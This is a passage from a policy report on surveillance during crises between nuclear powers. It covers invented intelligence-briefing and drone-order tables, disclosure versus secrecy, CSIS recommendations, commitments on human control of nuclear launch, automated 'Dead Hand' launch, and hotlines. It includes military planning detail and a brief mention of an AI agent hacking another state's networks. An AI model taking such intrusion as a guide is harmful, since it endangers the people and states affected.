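Agahi cites Minab as a warning for nuclear decisions. The comparison has limits, because planners chose the Minab targets in advance instead of reacting to a missile alert. A closer parallel would be a conventional strike on a building that A's database still lists as an ordinary depot after B has moved nuclear warheads into it. A would have attacked B's nuclear forces without knowing it, and B would have good reason to suspect that A knew.

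### A briefing that shows its evidence

Officials cannot check every image and message, but a good briefing can help them spot the most likely errors. It should separate what sensors detected from what analysts infer about intent. It should also separate probability from confidence, because analysts can judge something 70 percent likely with little evidence for that figure. CSIS notes that people rely too heavily on the first thing they learn, so the briefing should not open with the software's conclusion.

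The example below is invented. It would suit the hours when an adversary's forces are moving, because officials would have no time to read it after a missile warning.

| Part of the briefing | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is State B preparing to fire its mobile missiles? |
| What sensors observed | Eight of 12 launchers left their garrison between 02:00 and 04:00. High confidence. |
| What analysts infer | B is probably dispersing the launchers to protect them (about 70 percent). Low confidence, because there are few similar cases. |
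| Sources | Intercepted order to move, 01:50; allied report of an order to move, 03:00; radar image, 04:10; AI alert about unusual movement, 04:15. |
| Independence | Two separate sources, not four. The allied report comes from the same intercept, and the AI alert uses the radar image. |
| Known weaknesses | Developers have not tested the image software against B's decoys. B may know that its messages are not secure. |
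| Dissent | One agency puts the chance that B is preparing to fire at 50 percent, because the crews did not follow their usual exercise pattern. |
| What is missing | Any view of the eastern road since 04:10, and any information about warheads. |
| What would raise concern | Warheads leaving storage, or crews preparing launch sites. |
| What would lower concern | Launchers returning to the garrison, or staying under cover with no sign of warheads. |
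| Next update | 05:30, after the next satellite pass. |

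## Setting limits and telling the adversary

Officials who read that briefing might want a drone to watch the eastern road. Some would worry that the flight could look like preparation for an attack. An instruction to "avoid provocation" is too vague for a drone crew to follow, so a workable limit has to be something the crew can measure, such as a distance from the border. Officials also need to know what information they would lose by imposing the limit. CSIS thinks policymakers should understand that loss as clearly as the benefits.

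### Turning a worry into a limit

| Kind of limit | Worry | Workable version | Cost in information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | B will think the drone is about to enter its airspace | Stay at least 40 km outside the border | Coarser images, and more ground hidden behind hills |
| Target | B will fear for its nuclear weapons | Watch the road but not the warhead store | No sign if warheads leave storage |
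| Timing | A flight during B's air-defence exercise will look like part of an attack | Leave for the two hours of the exercise | A launcher driving at 40 km/h could end up anywhere within 80 km |
| Reversibility | B will mistake spying on its network for sabotage | Copy files but install nothing | Access ends when B repairs the flaw |
| Approval level | A crew will make a decision with strategic consequences | Only senior officials may move the flight closer | If approval takes 30 minutes, a launcher could drive 20 km |

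Suppose the road is 60 kilometres inside B. A drone 40 kilometres outside the border would watch it from 100 kilometres away, as in the earlier example of the 200-metre ridge. If the order let the drone fly within 10 kilometres of the border, it could make out objects about 30 percent smaller, and the ridge would hide about 780 metres of ground instead of 1,100.

The wider margin gives the crew more time to correct a mistake. At 570 kilometres an hour, a drone that turned towards the border by mistake would cross it in about one minute from 10 kilometres away, or about four minutes from 40 kilometres away.

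The order below is invented. It draws partly on a UN list, summarised by Su and colleagues, of the controls that states want people to have over autonomous weapons. People should be able to limit a weapon's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of use, change its mission and switch it off. The list is also useful for checking orders for surveillance drones.

| Part of the order | Instruction |
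|---|---|
| Question | Have any of the eight launchers that left the garrison used the eastern road? |
| Aircraft | One unarmed drone, broadcasting its position |
| Place | 18 km up, at least 40 km outside B's border |
| Targets | The road and the shelters beside it, but not the warhead store |
| Time | 05:30 to 11:30, then leave unless officials renew the order |
| Equipment | Camera and imaging radar, with no jamming |
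| Lost link or doubtful navigation | Turn away from the border and return to base |
| Interception or gunfire | Leave; send no escort and do not retaliate without the president's approval |
| Changes | The crew may move farther away, but only senior officials may approve moving closer |
| Message to B | Before takeoff, give the route and times, and say that the drone is unarmed |
| Stop early | If a satellite answers the question first |

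If ridges hide most of the road, officials probably can't answer the question with a drone that flies only where the order allows. They should then refuse the flight or use a radar satellite, because B could react badly even if the drone collects nothing useful.

### When to tell the adversary

CSIS notes that open surveillance can signal a government's intentions. B can use radar to check whether the drone follows the route A described and leaves at 11:30, but it cannot confirm from the ground that the drone is unarmed or find out what A will do with the images. A's message will therefore reassure B most if B mainly fears a surprise incursion. If B has few launchers and A is moving bombers forward, B may take the same message as a warning that A is choosing targets.

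The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 dealt with some of these doubts. Members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory after giving 72 hours' notice. The host could inspect the plane beforehand, and any member could obtain the images. The treaty is a good model for peacetime, but three days' notice would be far too long when the aircraft are looking for moving launchers. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

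A government gains little from hiding a satellite launch, because a rival with infrared warning satellites will see the rocket. Announcing the launch in advance makes the rival less likely to mistake the rocket for a missile, though the rival may still fear what the satellite will do in orbit. Launching before a crisis would also help, since CSIS expects familiar tools to seem less escalatory.

Secrecy makes more sense when disclosure would destroy the source, as it would with most cyber intrusions. Secrecy can also let the other side ignore an intrusion without embarrassment. Soviet radars tracked American U-2 spy planes from their first flights over the country in 1956. Moscow complained privately but said little in public, because it could not shoot them down. When it shot one down in May 1960, the United States claimed the plane had been studying the weather. The Soviet leader Nikita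 Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

The risk of discovery grows with the number of secret flights. If each flight has a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of 20 flights is discovered is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Officials should assess the whole series before they approve the first flight. They should go ahead only if they need the information, cannot get it openly and could accept discovery at the worst point in a crisis. Preparing a true statement in advance would also help.

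### What CSIS recommended

The CSIS study ends with four recommendations. Officials should get to know surveillance tools before a crisis, through training, exercises and everyday use. Nuclear and conventional planners should prepare together for conventional crises between nuclear powers. Governments should discuss warning and surveillance with allies and potential adversaries. Governments should also have tools and procedures for disclosing surveillance when they want to send a signal.

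Governments have since done some of this, though it is unclear whether the study influenced them. The closest match is joint planning by the United States and South Korea. In July 2024 they agreed on guidelines for combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear operations, and they held a tabletop exercise soon afterwards. Their planners are working together, but may not have agreed on which drones to fly in a crisis.

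The United States has also become more willing to disclose intelligence. It publicly warned of Russian plans before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and released the video of the Black Sea drone collision in 2023. In both cases it exposed Russian behaviour, which is much easier than admitting to a secret flight of its own.

Progress on the other two recommendations is harder to see. American forces now use AI analysis every day, but the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike evidently did not understand its limits. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, but the Pentagon statement in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) does not mention surveillance or what either side would find threatening.

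### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have written more rules about who may launch nuclear weapons than about how they may watch each other. The main commitments as of late 2026 vary a good deal in status and scope.

| Commitment | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a later administration can change | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
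| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Law that states a policy but does not ban any system | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for people to act to carry out a president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Not binding; the United States and Russia voted against it | Risks of AI across nuclear command, control and communications |
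| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Chinese written summary and an American official's spoken account | AI in general, or "major" military actions, depending on the account |

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022. Su and colleagues found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems. A 2023 bill in Congress would have gone further than the 2024 act by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

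In 2024, the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had made this commitment. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement.

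The accounts of the talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 differ more. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but does not mention military or nuclear decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a stronger account on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside Xinhua's. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

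TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. The Minab strike would have met a weak version of Bessent's standard, because people made the final decisions.

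Su and colleagues find no agreed meaning of human control. It could mean that a person must approve each action ("in the loop"), or only that a person supervises and can step in ("on the loop"). The 2022 American wording seems to cover some warning and analysis because it includes actions that inform the president, but governments have not said which actions those are. The narrower 2024 statement would be met even if AI misread a radar track, combined it with a duplicated report and warned the president that an attack was probably under way, as long as the president made the decision to launch.

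Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself, because it could seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Their objections helped keep it out of the updated version of a US-led 2023 declaration on military AI. Other critics think the principle is too vague.

Few agreements limit surveillance itself, but the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea requires ships watching other ships to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Su and colleagues suggest it as a model for rules on AI-enabled military systems. They also cite a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters, which China has joined. Similar rules for drones could set minimum distances without requiring either side to reveal its software.

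### Why a state might automate anyway

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a leader might try to make the threat believable by handing the launch decision to a computer. A driver in a game of chicken gains a similar advantage by throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve.

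The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. Once someone switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a state using automation to protect a conquest.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested the credibility and effectiveness of automated nuclear threats in surveys of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help it. The results were more mixed than the 2026 article's summary, which says that automation made Russia's nuclear threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Among the members of parliament,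 automated threats were more effective than other explicit nuclear threats but not significantly more credible. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending than vague threats did.

Respondents only imagined the automated system, but in a real crisis NATO would need a reason to believe that Russia had given up control. Russia could announce an automated system and secretly keep an off switch. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the idea could tempt a leader than that it would work. Giving in to that temptation would be dangerous because a fully automated system would have no one like Petrov to question a false alarm.

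### Hotlines, launch notices and treaty data

Governments can also learn about each other without intruding. A hotline lets leaders hear what the other side says it is doing. The caller may lie, but governments can sometimes use sensors to check a specific claim, such as a claim that a single research rocket has just launched from a particular site. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and added a link for cyber incidents under a 2013 agreement.

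A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China had suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they have made limited use of it.

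In September 2026, China and the United States both confirmed in writing a new channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet that includes it. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November, and disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks.

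It is also unclear which incidents the AI channel will cover. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest that an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers could be one such incident. They say each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and that any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. A failure in AI software that analyses satellite images might not be covered, even if it made one side think the other was about to attack.

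Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. China has no comparable standing agreement with the United States, but it gave some notice before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and neither country can give advance notice of an accidental launch. When the Indian missile landed near Mian Channu in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. In May 2025, by contrast, senior officers from the two countries arranged their ceasefire by telephone.

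The United States and Russia have lost a much richer source of information. New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, and sent notices of many movements in between. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States then withheld most of its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

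Satellite images still show how many silos Russia has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Inspectors used to be able to check that on missiles they selected. Russia has the same gap in what it knows about American missiles. Each side now has to estimate the number or try to steal it from the other's computer networks.
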